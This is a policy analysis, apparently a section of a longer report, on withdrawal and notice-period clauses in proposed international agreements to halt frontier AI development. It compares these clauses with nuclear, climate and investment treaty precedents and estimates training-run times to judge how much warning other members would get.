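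Early in a halt, the leader's departure is probably more dangerous than the follower's. The leader starts at the frontier, so any further progress extends its lead. The follower has to catch up first, which gives the leader time to restart its own work. This difference narrows later as the follower accumulates chips.

The MIRI draft would change which state counts as the leader by capping new training below the scale of many existing models. It lists the loss of the American technological lead among its drawbacks. With everyone held below the old frontier, a departing state's head start would depend heavily on how many chips and experienced researchers it had. The United States might then value staying less than it would under a pause that froze its lead.

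Any state approaching decisive capability would also alarm the others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts models of how states signal their intentions in a crisis. In its scenario, one state is about to gain a decisive advantage and tries to convince another that it would not use that advantage to override the other's sovereignty. If it fails, preventive conflict may follow.

Giving notice of withdrawal would do very little to show restraint. The prospect of conflict might keep a state in the agreement. If other states had an even chance of stopping its project by sabotage or force, a 40 per cent chance of winning would fall to 20 per cent, just below the threshold in the example. But such deterrence is dangerous, because a state that misjudged it could start a war.

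### Leaving openly or cheating in secret

A state that wants forbidden AI could also stay in the agreement and build it in secret. Helfer asks why any government would withdraw publicly when it could cheat with little risk of discovery, and answers that it depends on the problem the treaty solves. When states need a common standard, such as one language for air traffic control, secret deviation is pointless, and a state that wants a different standard does better to threaten openly to leave. Cheating is more attractive when each state gains by breaking the rule while the others keep it, as with a halt on AI development.

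Unlike a state that cheats, a state that leaves lawfully announces its intention and exposes itself to questions about its reasons. In an AI agreement, the announcement would also alert rivals, who could prepare to restart development, and this reduces the departing state's chance of winning.

A state that leaves also loses information. Helfer points out that a state that withdraws can no longer appoint its nationals to a treaty's monitoring bodies or take part in its meetings, whereas a state in breach usually keeps its membership. A state that cheated in secret would keep learning from inspectors what its rivals were doing while hiding its own work.

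The simple model can include the choice between cheating in secret and leaving openly. For a state with a 40 per cent chance of winning, leaving openly was worth 16.4. Suppose that an undetected secret project would raise that chance to 60 per cent, because the other members would remain halted, and that early discovery would leave the state with −4. Cheating is then better than leaving openly as long as the chance of discovery is below 31 per cent. If inspections are good enough to raise the chance of discovery above that, the state would rather leave.

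If drafters then raise the cost of exit to 9, leaving openly is worth 9.4, slightly less than staying. But cheating is still better than staying unless the chance of discovery is at least 53 per cent. Raising the cost of exit without improving inspections could therefore lead a government that would have left openly to cheat in secret, which is worse for everyone else.

A 1984 experiment described by Helfer supports the idea that exit clauses draw out potential cheats. John Orbell and his colleagues let players in a prisoner's dilemma leave the game for a fixed payment. More of the cheats than the cooperators left, although the researchers had expected the opposite because cooperators earned less. A trade agreement might benefit from losing its least reliable members in this way. Members of an AI agreement would benefit less, because a cheat that left could still endanger them.

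A state can also combine violation with withdrawal, as North Korea did when it broke its safeguards obligations before announcing that it would leave the NPT. Much of the preparation can be lawful. Helfer cites a concern, reported in 2005, that Iran could build nuclear plants for peaceful purposes under the NPT, give 90 days' notice of withdrawal and then use the plants to make weapons. A member of an AI agreement might similarly acquire chips and recruit engineers for permitted work, planning to withdraw and use them for prohibited work.

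Helfer doubts that following the legal procedure for withdrawal would protect the reputation of a state that took the agreement's benefits and dodged its burdens, because other governments would see what it had done. Reputation may matter little to a state that expects to win the AI race. Public withdrawal therefore gives real warning only if inspectors watch closely enough to keep the state from doing most of its preparation before it gives notice.

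### Whether one departure leads to others

The Washington Naval Treaty ended after one member gave notice. It held the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. Many Japanese naval officers resented the lower share and thought it dangerous. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the treaty expired for all five members at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. The treaty's limit had been 35,000.

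Japan was a follower that the agreement kept in third place, and it left when it thought it could do better alone. After Japan walked out of a London conference in January 1936, the United States, Britain and France stayed and agreed on new limits, with a clause that let them exceed those limits if an outside power did. They soon used the clause, and by 1938 they had raised the maximum size of a battleship to 45,000 tons, so an outsider largely determined what their agreement allowed.

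Japan's notice legally ended the treaty for everyone, so the case cannot show whether the other members would have stayed in it. Statistical work on withdrawals from other treaties is more direct evidence. The 2019 study by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, as Schmidt cites it, found that one state's exit makes others more likely to follow.

A departure can also harm cooperation outside the treaty. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, tested this with 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2010. States withdrew from them unilaterally 572 times. Schmidt kept the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave, because later exits might be reactions to earlier ones.

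For each case, he counted how many of the departing state's existing treaties other countries ratified each year. He then compared the departing state's fellow members with similar countries outside the treaty, before and after the announcement. He matched the two groups on trade and past cooperation with the departing state, power, level of democracy and several other measures. He estimated the harm as any gap that opened after the announcement, beyond the earlier difference.

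Fellow members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer such treaties over the seven years that began with the announcement. For an average treaty with about 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. Countries outside the treaty also knew about the exit but did not change their behaviour. Schmidt concludes that withdrawal damages a state's relations with the partners it abandons, but not its general reputation.

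Finke relies on reputation to keep great powers in line, but reputation protects an AI agreement less if only its members react when a state leaves. An agreement between the United States and China would then put very few of their other relationships at risk, while one that included nearly every country would put most of them at risk. The harm from leaving was also greater when a major power left, when the treaty had at least 20 members, and when it concerned security or trade. When a state left a security or trade treaty, the harm spread to other subjects as well.

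Even so, an 8 per cent fall in treaty ratifications is small compared with a decisive advantage in AI. The estimate comes mostly from agreements with far lower stakes, since only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties.

Schmidt looked closely at one security case, France's 1966 withdrawal from the NATO agreement on the status of allied forces. President Johnson ordered American officials not to retaliate, but senior American and West German officials sought tougher terms from France to punish it. NATO members joined fewer treaties with France until about 1970, and cooperation had recovered by 1972. No other member followed France in withdrawing, and the allies concluded several agreements without it, including the NPT.

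When a state leaves a treaty, the remaining members sometimes improve it. Schmidt (2024), in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, argues that an exit pushes them to adopt reforms that keep cooperation going, even as it hinders negotiations on other subjects. Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements will the public follow*, considers chains of withdrawal unlikely and expects the Paris climate agreement to continue without the United States. Her evidence is that public support held up well in other countries, but governments weighing a military danger might pay less attention to public support.

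Powerful states can also use a joint exit to pressure other members to follow them. Helfer describes how the United States and the European Communities left the old GATT after ratifying the agreement that created the World Trade Organization. Developing countries then had to accept the new, broader terms to keep the benefits. If the United States and China came to dislike an AI agreement, they could leave together and put the smaller members in the same position.

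Whether other states follow a departing one depends mostly on what they still gain by staying. NATO kept protecting its members against the Soviet Union after France reduced its role, so they had reason to remain. An agreement to halt AI would offer China much less after the United States left. If staying halted while a rival raced were worth 0 in the example, even a state with no chance of winning would do better to leave, since a renewed race is worth 4 and the exit cost is 2. China would probably follow quickly, and might leave first if it expected the United States to leave.

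Most smaller members could not join the race. They might stay to keep their access to permitted AI systems, although the limits would no longer protect them without the two largest powers. The departure of one small state with few chips would change little for the other members, so they would have no reason to follow it.

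## How much notice a departing state should give

The harm a departure does depends partly on how much warning the other members get while the departing state is still bound. The main AI proposals differ on the notice period. Finke recommends four months, while the MIRI draft requires twelve. A long period gives members time to react to a state that leaves to build forbidden AI, but it also holds back a state that wants to leave because a non-party is catching up.

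### What members can do with the time

A departing state may take back its notice before the period ends, so the other members can use that time to try to change its mind. Peacock and colleagues point out that a short period leaves less room for renegotiation. Even two years may be too little, which is how long Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union gives a departing country to settle the terms of its exit, unless the members agree to extend the time. Britain gave notice in March 2017 and, after several extensions, left in January 2020.

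Inspectors also keep their access during the notice period. Under the MIRI draft, a member must acknowledge another member's concern about its conduct within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, can call for an inspection of a suspected site, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours. At that speed, inspectors could check a departing state's main data centres within weeks. But the Council approves inspections by consensus, so either country could presumably block one on its own territory just after giving notice. An exception to the consensus rule for states that have given notice would close this gap.

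The remaining members can use the notice period to prepare for the state's departure, for instance by drawing up research programmes or changing their rules on chip exports. They must also keep to the agreement's limits, however, so they can plan forbidden work but not begin it.

General treaty law places a few requirements on a departing state beyond the agreed notice period. *Exiting Custom* (Helfer, 2010) lists good faith and reasonable notice among the procedural limits on leaving a treaty. A departing state also remains responsible for what it did as a member, so leaving would not excuse a forbidden training run started during its notice period.

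### The terms in existing treaties

Some treaties have a waiting period as well as a notice period. Under the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, a member could not give notice until three years after the protocol entered into force for that member, and its withdrawal took effect a year after the notice. Canada gave notice under this procedure in 2011.

The table compares the terms of the main treaties with those of the AI proposals. One of the proposals, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), is a short draft treaty that would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, the same cap as in the MIRI draft.

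| Agreement | Waiting period | Notice period |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | None | 3 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | None | 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | None | 90 days |
| New START (2010) | None | 3 months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | None | 6 months |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | None | 6 months |
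| START (1991) | None | 6 months |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | 1 year | 1 year |
| Nuclear ban treaty (2017) | None | 12 months |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | 4 years | 1 year |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 3 years | 1 year |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Could not end before 31 December 1936 | 2 years |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | None | Just over 3 months |
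| Finke's proposal (2026) | None | 4 months |
| Miotti's draft (2023) | None | 6 months |
| MIRI draft (2025) | None | 12 months |

Most of the weapons treaties require three to six months' notice, while the environmental ones require a year. Leaving a weapons treaty is more dangerous, but a government that thinks its survival is at stake wants to be able to leave quickly, and negotiators have mostly allowed this. Short notice was also less risky when forbidden weapons took years to build. Japan gave notice under the naval treaty in December 1934 and began building the *Yamato* in 1937, and North Korea's first nuclear test came more than three years after its second withdrawal announcement. Short notice would be riskier in an AI agreement, because a state with enough working chips could train a powerful AI model in a few months.

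About 36 per cent of the 619 environmental agreements that Peacock and colleagues studied state no notice period. Just over a quarter of the 619 require less than 12 months' notice, about 34 per cent exactly 12 months, and about 2 per cent more. Slightly more than half of the agreements that state a period therefore use 12 months. That is also the Vienna Convention's default for treaties without an exit clause, and negotiators may have copied a familiar number.

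Agreements on other subjects vary more. Huysmans and Crombez (2016), in *Exit Clauses*, cite research by Barbara Koremenos in which more than half of the agreements depart from the 12-month default. Finke places a four-month period at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed, which is short but not unusual. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, argues that details such as the notice period help stop states from using exit clauses opportunistically. If so, a percentile is little help in choosing a notice period for an AI agreement, because few of the agreements in such a sample forbid anything as valuable to a departing state as what an AI agreement would forbid.

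### Waiting for a change of government

The United States has left the Paris Agreement on climate change twice, and the two cases show when a notice period can last longer than the government that gave notice. The agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, and members could not give notice for the first three years. Huikuri (2023) recounts that President Trump announced the American withdrawal on 1 June 2017 but had to wait for this period to end. The United States gave notice on the first possible day, 4 November 2019, and its membership ended a year later, one day after the presidential election that Joe Biden won. Biden brought the country back in February 2021, after 107 days outside.

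Forty-one months passed between Trump's announcement that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement and its exit, and the notice period accounted for only 12 of them. If Trump could have given notice on the day of his announcement, the United States would have left in June 2018, with more than half of his term remaining. With 15 months' notice instead of 12, the United States would have remained a member until 4 February 2021, and Biden, who took office on 20 January, could have cancelled the notice and prevented the exit.

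The same terms delayed the second withdrawal much less. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and gave notice within days. The waiting period had long expired, so the withdrawal took effect in January 2026, with three years of his term left.

A notice period that lasts past an election is useful if only the current government wants to leave. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* argues that a single exit often reflects only the politics and preferences of the country that leaves. But the notice period would have to last four years to guarantee a presidential election before every American exit, and neither the United States nor China would accept four years of restraint after discovering that the other was cheating. The benefit would also be uneven, because China's leaders do not face competitive elections.

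Staying in the Paris Agreement also required little of an unwilling government. Each country sets its own emissions target, and Finke notes that by September 2025 only 57 of 194 parties had submitted the plans due that February. In an AI agreement, a government waiting to leave would have to keep its chips under inspection and its researchers away from forbidden work. The longer the notice period, the more it would gain by cheating.

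### The case for four months

Finke begins with a member that has good reason to leave because a non-party is building a data centre that would let it catch up. Members should be free to resume development in time to stay ahead. Finke uses construction times from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres. The fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale centre, which would draw about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, would take 12 months, but the fastest completed build of a frontier facility took about four. A member that had to wait longer than four months might find the non-party already training.

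Finke's figure depends on construction times staying as they are and on members having no reliable way to prevent or foresee growth in a non-party's computing power. With good monitoring of chip sales, members might learn of planned growth months before construction began and could accept a longer notice period.

The appropriate notice period also depends on the size of the limit. Finke assumes a limit of roughly what one American data centre now contributes to a frontier training run. A non-party could reach the MIRI draft's much lower cap of 10^24 FLOP without a gigawatt facility, since 1,000 H100 chips at full speed would take under 12 days. A model of that size would not put the non-party ahead, because members would still have larger models trained before the agreement. The time an outsider would need to pass the best existing systems therefore matters most under the MIRI draft, and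 construction is only part of that time.

Four months could be too long if members were slow to recognise the danger. If they took two months to notice the non-party's building site and another to agree on its purpose, a member that then gave notice would not be free of the agreement until three months after the building was finished. However, a member that gave notice promptly could start training as soon as the non-party's building was ready, because it would already have data centres running permitted AI. It would also have more experienced staff than the non-party.

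### The case for twelve months

Scher and colleagues wrote the MIRI draft's exit clause to guard against a state that leaves in order to build what the agreement forbids. They cite the Chemical Weapons Convention's 90 days and the Outer Space Treaty's one year as precedents. They choose one year because the departing state must cooperate in removing or disabling its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and they want to allow ample time for that. Under the draft's deadlines, checking suspicions would take only weeks, so the time needed for the physical work must account for the length of the notice period.

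Miotti's draft falls between the two, requiring six months' notice and a written statement of the extraordinary events behind the withdrawal. It has no rule about removing chips. Members would have to report the amount and location of their large concentrations of advanced hardware, but the draft doesn't limit how much they may own, so a departing state could lawfully spend the six months buying more.

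Finke's argument limits notice to the longest time a threatened member can safely wait. Scher and colleagues' argument requires at least the time the other members need to make a departure safe. No single notice period can satisfy both, because the second is three times as long as the first. The choice therefore depends on whether a departure by a threatened member or one that endangers the others is more likely or more harmful.

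### How much warning members would get

A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the MIRI draft's cap, would take 100,000 H100 chips about 58 days at their full theoretical speed of 10^15 operations a second each. With 10,000 chips it would take about 579 days. Training usually achieves only part of that speed. At a third of it, the run would take about 174 days with 100,000 chips and almost five years with 10,000.

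Companies publish little about their largest training runs. Scher and colleagues found confident estimates of training computation for only some models. The biggest runs of 2026 may well exceed 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run ten times larger would take ten times as long on the same chips.

A state that respects its notice period cannot begin the run until the period ends. Other members therefore get a warning equal to the notice period plus the length of the run. The table gives this in days for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, with the total warning based on chips working at a third of full speed.

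| H100 chips | Run at full speed | Run at a third of full speed | Warning with 4 months' notice | Warning with 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 579 | 1,736 | 1,858 | 2,101 |
| 100,000 | 58 | 174 | 296 | 539 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 17 | 139 | 382 |

For a state with 10,000 chips, it makes little difference whether the notice period is four months or twelve, because the training run would take years. With a million chips, almost all the warning comes from the notice period, so twelve months gives nearly three times as much warning as four. Drafters should therefore base the notice period on the chip stocks that members may hold later. If stocks doubled every six months, as in Gan's model of a pause, a state would go from 100,000 chips to a million in 20 months.

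The table covers only computing time. A state would also need time to prepare data, fix failures and adapt the finished model to its purpose, which would lengthen the warning. But it might start from an existing model, which would shorten the training run.

### Preparation during the notice period

The figures above are for a state that already has its chips installed in a working data centre. Suppose a state needs a year to build one and then 174 days to train. If it could leave without notice and started building on the day of its announcement, the others would have 539 days' warning. Requiring 12 months' notice would not lengthen that warning if the agreement let the state build during the notice period. If the state could not start building until the period ended, the others would have 904 days.

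A notice period protects the other members only as far as it delays work the departing state still has to do. Apart from construction, a government could hire engineers, collect training data, secure electricity supplies and test its methods on small runs during the notice period. Under the MIRI draft, a state that had given notice could also keep requesting approval for training runs below the cap, unless the members changed the rules.

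Members could instead agree that notice triggers a freeze. The departing state would add no chips and build no data centres, and inspectors would approve no new training runs on its territory. Miotti's six-month notice period with such a freeze would probably protect members better than 12 months without one. A state could get round the freeze by preparing before it gives notice, under cover of permitted uses, so limits on chip stocks would have to apply from the start of membership.

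The MIRI draft goes further than a freeze, because the state would end the notice period with fewer chips than it started with. If that worked, the run times in the table would no longer apply, and the state would have to rebuild from very little. If the state refused, the other members would know that it intended to keep its chips and would have the rest of the 12 months to respond. A four-month notice period would leave them much less time.

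### Notice when an outsider is racing

Twelve months is a long time at the recent pace of AI development. A common measure of progress is the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, it grows 1.7-fold during the three months' notice that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, twofold during Finke's four months, 2.8-fold during Miotti's six and eightfold during the MIRI draft's twelve.

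Members of an agreement would have halted, but a non-party might still be advancing at that rate. Suppose its systems can handle tasks a quarter as long as the members' best systems can. If that length doubles every four months, the non-party catches up in eight months. A member that gives notice at the start would be free after four months under Finke's proposal and after six under Miotti's, both before the non-party catches up. Under the MIRI draft it would be free after twelve months, when the non-party's systems could handle tasks twice as long as its own.

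This example probably exaggerates the danger, because the recent pace depends on companies with enormous numbers of chips. Non-parties would have far fewer, especially if members refused to sell to them. But a member that was cheating might have many. Under the MIRI draft, a state that discovered the cheating would have to stay halted and give up its own large clusters during the 12-month notice period. It would have a strong reason to avoid that wait, and might argue that the cheating was a material breach that allowed it to suspend the agreement at once.

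### Leaving on the same day

Once one member gives notice, the others can too. If the United States gave notice and China did so a week later, China would be free of the agreement a week after the United States, whether the notice period was four months or twelve. The gap depends on how quickly the second government decides, so one that took three months to give notice would be free three months after the first.

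A clause could remove this disadvantage by letting any member that responds to another's notice leave on the same date. The longer period would then be more valuable, because the others could use all of it for diplomacy and inspections without falling behind. Leaving to gain a head start would also be less attractive, because the departing state would lose most of that head start. The drawback is that one notice could lead members to leave the agreement more quickly. Between the United States and China, that would probably happen anyway, since neither would want to stay halted while the other raced.

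Members could also tie the length of notice to the reason for leaving. The rule would be 12 months and a freeze, but four months would apply if inspectors confirmed that a non-party was building a facility large enough to overtake the members. The inspectors would need to report within weeks, and the longer period would apply if they could not agree. Without this provision, 12 months is better for an agreement built around the United States and China. Members can respond to an outsider by loosening the limits together, without anyone leaving, but if either major power left, the others would have little protection beyond the advance warning.

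## Obligations that continue after a state has left

A notice period restrains a departing state only until it ends. Drafters can add obligations that bind a state after its withdrawal takes effect. A former member of an AI agreement might have to keep admitting inspectors, for example, or keep secret what it had learned about other members' chips. Finke recommends no such obligations, so a state would be free of the agreement after its four months' notice. Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give up its large chip clusters before it left.

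### What withdrawal ends

Unless a treaty provides otherwise, Article 70 of the Vienna Convention releases a withdrawing state "from any obligation further to perform the treaty" (text as printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1987). Withdrawal does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation that arose from carrying out the treaty before the state left.

Suppose a member of an AI agreement owes dues, has handed 1,000 chips to another country under the agreement and has secretly trained a forbidden model. It still owes the dues after it leaves, and withdrawal does not entitle it to take back the chips. It also remains liable for training the model. The general law of state responsibility requires a state that has broken an obligation to restore the earlier situation as far as it can, so the other members could still demand that it delete the model. But once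 it has left, it could lawfully train a similar one.

Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties protects completed acts better than promises about future conduct. When a state withdraws, its duty to keep chips under seal ends, but any transfer of chips it has already completed is not undone. The article applies only where a treaty does not provide otherwise, so drafters can make the sealing duty outlast membership.

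### Duties that bind without a treaty

Some treaty rules also exist as customary law, and under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention a state that leaves the treaty must still obey them. A state that left the Chemical Weapons Convention would still be barred from using chemical weapons, because most governments regard the ban on their use as custom. It would no longer have to admit the convention's inspectors, however, because custom includes no inspection system.

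A cap on AI training would become customary law only if states generally observed it and did so because they thought the law required it. The International Court of Justice held in 1969 that custom can form quickly, but it required extensive and almost uniform practice, including by the states that a rule specially affects. Compliance by an agreement's members would be weak evidence of custom, since they might only be keeping their treaty promises. If the United States or China left in order to exceed the cap, its departure would be evidence against a customary rule.

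A more general duty might apply sooner. Customary international law requires states to take care that activities under their control do not significantly harm the environment of other states. In July 2025, the same court advised that this duty covers greenhouse gas emissions and also binds states outside the climate treaties. Other governments could argue by analogy that a former member must take care not to build AI that endangers them. The analogy is untested, and a duty of care does not set a specific limit in FLOP. A government that believed it could control its AI would argue that it was already meeting the duty.

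### The gap in nuclear safeguards

The IAEA conducts its nuclear inspections, known as safeguards, under a separate agreement with each state. The standard kind, a comprehensive safeguards agreement, covers all the nuclear material in the country, but it ends if the state leaves the NPT.

*Securing Irreversible IAEA Safeguards to Close the Next NPT Loophole* (Goldschmidt, 2015) describes what happens when a state that has lawfully built a uranium enrichment plant withdraws from the NPT. Once the withdrawal takes effect, the state's comprehensive safeguards agreement lapses by its own terms and inspectors lose their right of entry. The state can then make weapons material in the same plant, and use the uranium it has already stockpiled, without violating any treaty.

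An older kind of agreement avoids the problem because it covers particular facilities, equipment or material and does not mention NPT membership. The IAEA published the model for it in the 1960s, before the NPT was in force, and India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, still have agreements of this kind. The state must accept inspections until it has returned the items or passed them to another country, or until they are no longer usable for nuclear work.

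A state can have both kinds of agreement at once. The item-specific agreement is suspended while the comprehensive one is in force and resumes if that one ends. So if a state imported one reactor under an item-specific agreement and built another itself, leaving the NPT would free only the second reactor from inspection.

### Attempts to close the gap

In September 2009, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1887. It urges states that export nuclear equipment to sell only to buyers who agree that safeguards on it will continue if their safeguards agreements end. The condition also covers material that the buyer produces with the equipment, but not material it produces independently. The resolution also encourages sellers to secure a right to reclaim the equipment if the buyer leaves the NPT. These provisions are not binding because the Council did not act under Chapter VII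 of the UN Charter, which lets it impose obligations.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, went further in June 2013 for enrichment and reprocessing equipment. Under its guidelines, sellers should insist on "effective safeguards in perpetuity". Officials from several member countries told Goldschmidt they meant to apply this by having the buyer promise to sign an item-specific safeguards agreement if its comprehensive one ever ended. If the buyer broke that promise, the seller could demand the equipment back and inspect it in the meantime.

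Goldschmidt thinks this would fail when it was needed, because a government that had just expelled the IAEA would be unlikely to sign a new agreement with it or admit the seller's inspectors. He wants the buyer to bring an item-specific agreement into force before any delivery. The agreement would cost almost nothing while dormant. He wants the nuclear-weapon states to accept such agreements for some of their own plants first, to avoid the appearance of a double standard. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands would follow, which should make it easier to persuade Brazil, Argentina and eventually Iran.

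Goldschmidt (2020), in *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal*, proposed acting through the Security Council. According to Ford's summary in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, the Council would pass a standing, legally binding resolution that applied to every country. The resolution would keep a departing state's sensitive plants under permanent safeguards and bar the state from using previously inspected material for weapons. It would also classify any notice of withdrawal as a threat to international peace, which is the legal condition for binding measures. In a narrower version, a notice would be classified this way only if the IAEA had already found the state in violation.

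The Council has not adopted such a resolution, and the NPT's members have not agreed on a similar measure. Germany and France made proposals on the subject in 2004. In a 2005 paper, the European Union asked members to affirm that nuclear equipment acquired for peaceful purposes stays under safeguards after a withdrawal. The United States and South Korea suggested in 2008 that departing states should return or eliminate what they had acquired. In 2014, a group of members that included Germany and the Netherlands again called for safeguards to continue after withdrawal. The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a paper from eleven mostly European countries, still listed discouraging withdrawal among its subjects.

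The United Nations expected the 2026 NPT review conference to consider "measures to address withdrawal from the Treaty". The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the conference president blamed several disagreements, above all one between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme. Withdrawal was not the main dispute, but the conference works by consensus, so disagreement on other subjects can also block a proposal on withdrawal.

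Ford, who was responsible for non-proliferation at the State Department until January 2021, blames Russia and China for the lack of progress. He argues that both tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly troubles the United States. This is an American official's view of rival governments, and it relies more on guesses about motives than his account of the non-aligned countries, a large group of mostly developing states. He says they see the NPT as an unequal bargain whose nuclear-armed members have not disarmed, and they object to anything that would make it harder for the other members to leave.

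Ford also finds a principled objection, that it seems unfair to change the exit terms states relied on when they ratified a treaty. An AI agreement could avoid that complaint by including continuing obligations in its original text, but it might still face the complaint about inequality. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would run the Executive Council and supervise every state's departure, including each other's.

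Drafters could also copy the item-specific method. Before AI chips were shipped, the buyer's government would agree to inspections of those chips for as long as they worked, even if it later left the agreement. This would suit countries that import all their advanced chips. It would cover China less well, because China now makes some of its own, and Resolution 1887 leaves out domestically made equipment.

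### Treaties that bind former members

Outside arms control, some treaties bind states that have left, through provisions known as survival or sunset clauses. The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, which protects foreign investors in energy projects, has one of the longest. Under Article 47, a withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, but investments that already exist on that date keep the treaty's protection for another 20 years. An investor can therefore take a former member to arbitration and claim compensation.

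Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty at the start of 2016. In 2017 Rockhopper, a British oil company, brought a claim against Italy for refusing it permission to develop an offshore field, and in 2022 the arbitrators awarded it about €190 million plus interest. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one arbitrator's appointment, not because Italy had left. France, Germany and Poland left in December 2023, and the European Union and the United Kingdom in 2025, largely because they thought the treaty protected fossil fuels at the expense of climate policy. Existing investments in France and Germany keep their protection until December 2043, 20 years after the two countries left.

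Several departing states have tried to limit the survival clause. In June 2024, the European Union and 26 of its members declared that the treaty's arbitration rules had never applied to disputes between an investor from one EU country and the government of another. Most arbitrators have rejected that argument, though the EU's court accepts it. Even if it succeeds, investors from outside the EU keep their rights. A survival clause is therefore weaker when most members want to escape it. In an AI agreement, the United States and China could agree to release each other from any continuing obligation, and smaller members could do little about it.

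Under Article 127 of the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, a departing state must still pay what it owes and cooperate with investigations that began before its withdrawal took effect. The court may also continue to consider any matter already before it by then. The Philippines gave notice of withdrawal in March 2018, a month after the prosecutor began examining killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs, and left a year later. In March 2025, Philippine police arrested Duterte, by then out of office, and the government sent him to The Hague. Judges there rejected his argument that the withdrawal had ended the court's jurisdiction.

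Duterte was arrested six years after the Philippines left, and only because a later president had fallen out with the Duterte family. If Duterte's allies had still been in power, Article 127 would probably have achieved nothing. Russia also remains answerable for what it did before it ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, but it ignores the judgments that the European Court of Human Rights keeps issuing against it.

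The Energy Charter Treaty has a stronger record because investors can start a case without the former member's consent and, if they win, try to seize its property abroad. A continuing obligation in an AI agreement would likewise be most reliable if other states could carry it out themselves, for example by holding the departing state's chips in another country. An obligation to admit inspectors would be less reliable because only the government that controls the territory can let them in.

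### Surrendering chips before departure

Under the third paragraph of Article XV of the MIRI draft, a departing state must work with the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that runs the agreement, to certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. In particular, it must remove from its territory all chip clusters above the 16-H100 limit, along with equipment for making advanced chips. The state must either move the equipment to a controlled location that the Executive Council approves or make it permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues say they know of no earlier withdrawal clause that goes this far. The closest proposal may be the one the United States and South Korea made in 2008.

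Other parts of the draft would make the duty easier to check, because when a state gave notice of withdrawal, inspectors would have a recent list of what it had to give up. Each member gives the agency a register of its clusters, with the location, type and serial numbers of the chips, and updates it every 90 days. Members must also announce any transfer of chips two weeks ahead. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors have overseen its destruction and the agency has a certificate.

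The draft also controls what a state can acquire before it withdraws. Members would normally get approval to buy AI chips from one another, because chips are typically useful for only a few years. Chipmaking equipment can produce new chips for much longer, so the whole Council would have to consent to each sale, after considering the risk that the buyer might leave. The Council could also cap annual production of AI chips, partly to lengthen the time a state would need to build superintelligence after withdrawal.

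Leaving would be expensive, particularly for a country with large AI companies. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, 100,000 chips are worth roughly $3 billion. Private companies own most of the chips. Scher and colleagues note that the US government can take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation, and suggest using this power to bring chips into monitored buildings. An American president who wanted to leave would probably have to use the same power to take companies' data centres, and might need Congress to pay for them.

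The rule on chipmaking equipment covers equipment for advanced computer chips in general, and the factories that use it often make processors for phones as well. If South Korea left, it would have to dismantle much of its largest export industry. The other members would lose one of their main sources of memory chips, so they might well prefer to let the factories run under inspection.

It is also unclear who would take custody of the hardware. If the United States were leaving, it could presumably use the Executive Council's consensus rule to reject any custodian that China proposed. In the version published by If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the agency alone approves the arrangement, which reduces that problem. Destroying the chips would avoid it, but the departing state could not get them back if it changed its mind.

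The duty covers only clusters, which leaves another gap for small sets of chips. Members may not split up clusters or pool small sets to evade the rules, but that prohibition ends when they leave. A state that then gathered 16,000 chips from 1,000 sets of 16 could reach the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in just over two days at a third of full speed. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about three years on the same chips. Scher and colleagues expect few large stocks of loose chips to remain once members have registered their clusters, and if they are right, this gap matters little.

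The draft imposes almost no duties on a state after it leaves. The article's third paragraph applies during the 12-month notice period. Scher and colleagues write that a departing state gives up its right to AI infrastructure, but the article does not forbid it from building a new data centre later. The draft relies on other members to refuse to sell it chips and, as a last resort, to act against it. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a treaty keep obligations in force after withdrawal, so drafters could require a former member to observe the training cap and admit inspectors for, say, ten years. Any violation in that period would then breach the treaty.

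### What a state cannot give back

If members shared the weights of safe AI systems, a departing state could return its copy and keep another. At one byte each, the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek's V3 model fit on a single ordinary storage drive. Inspectors could watch a state erase its known copies, but nobody could prove that no others existed. A better arrangement would let members use shared systems over a network while the weights stayed in a few guarded places, so that access could end on the day a state left.

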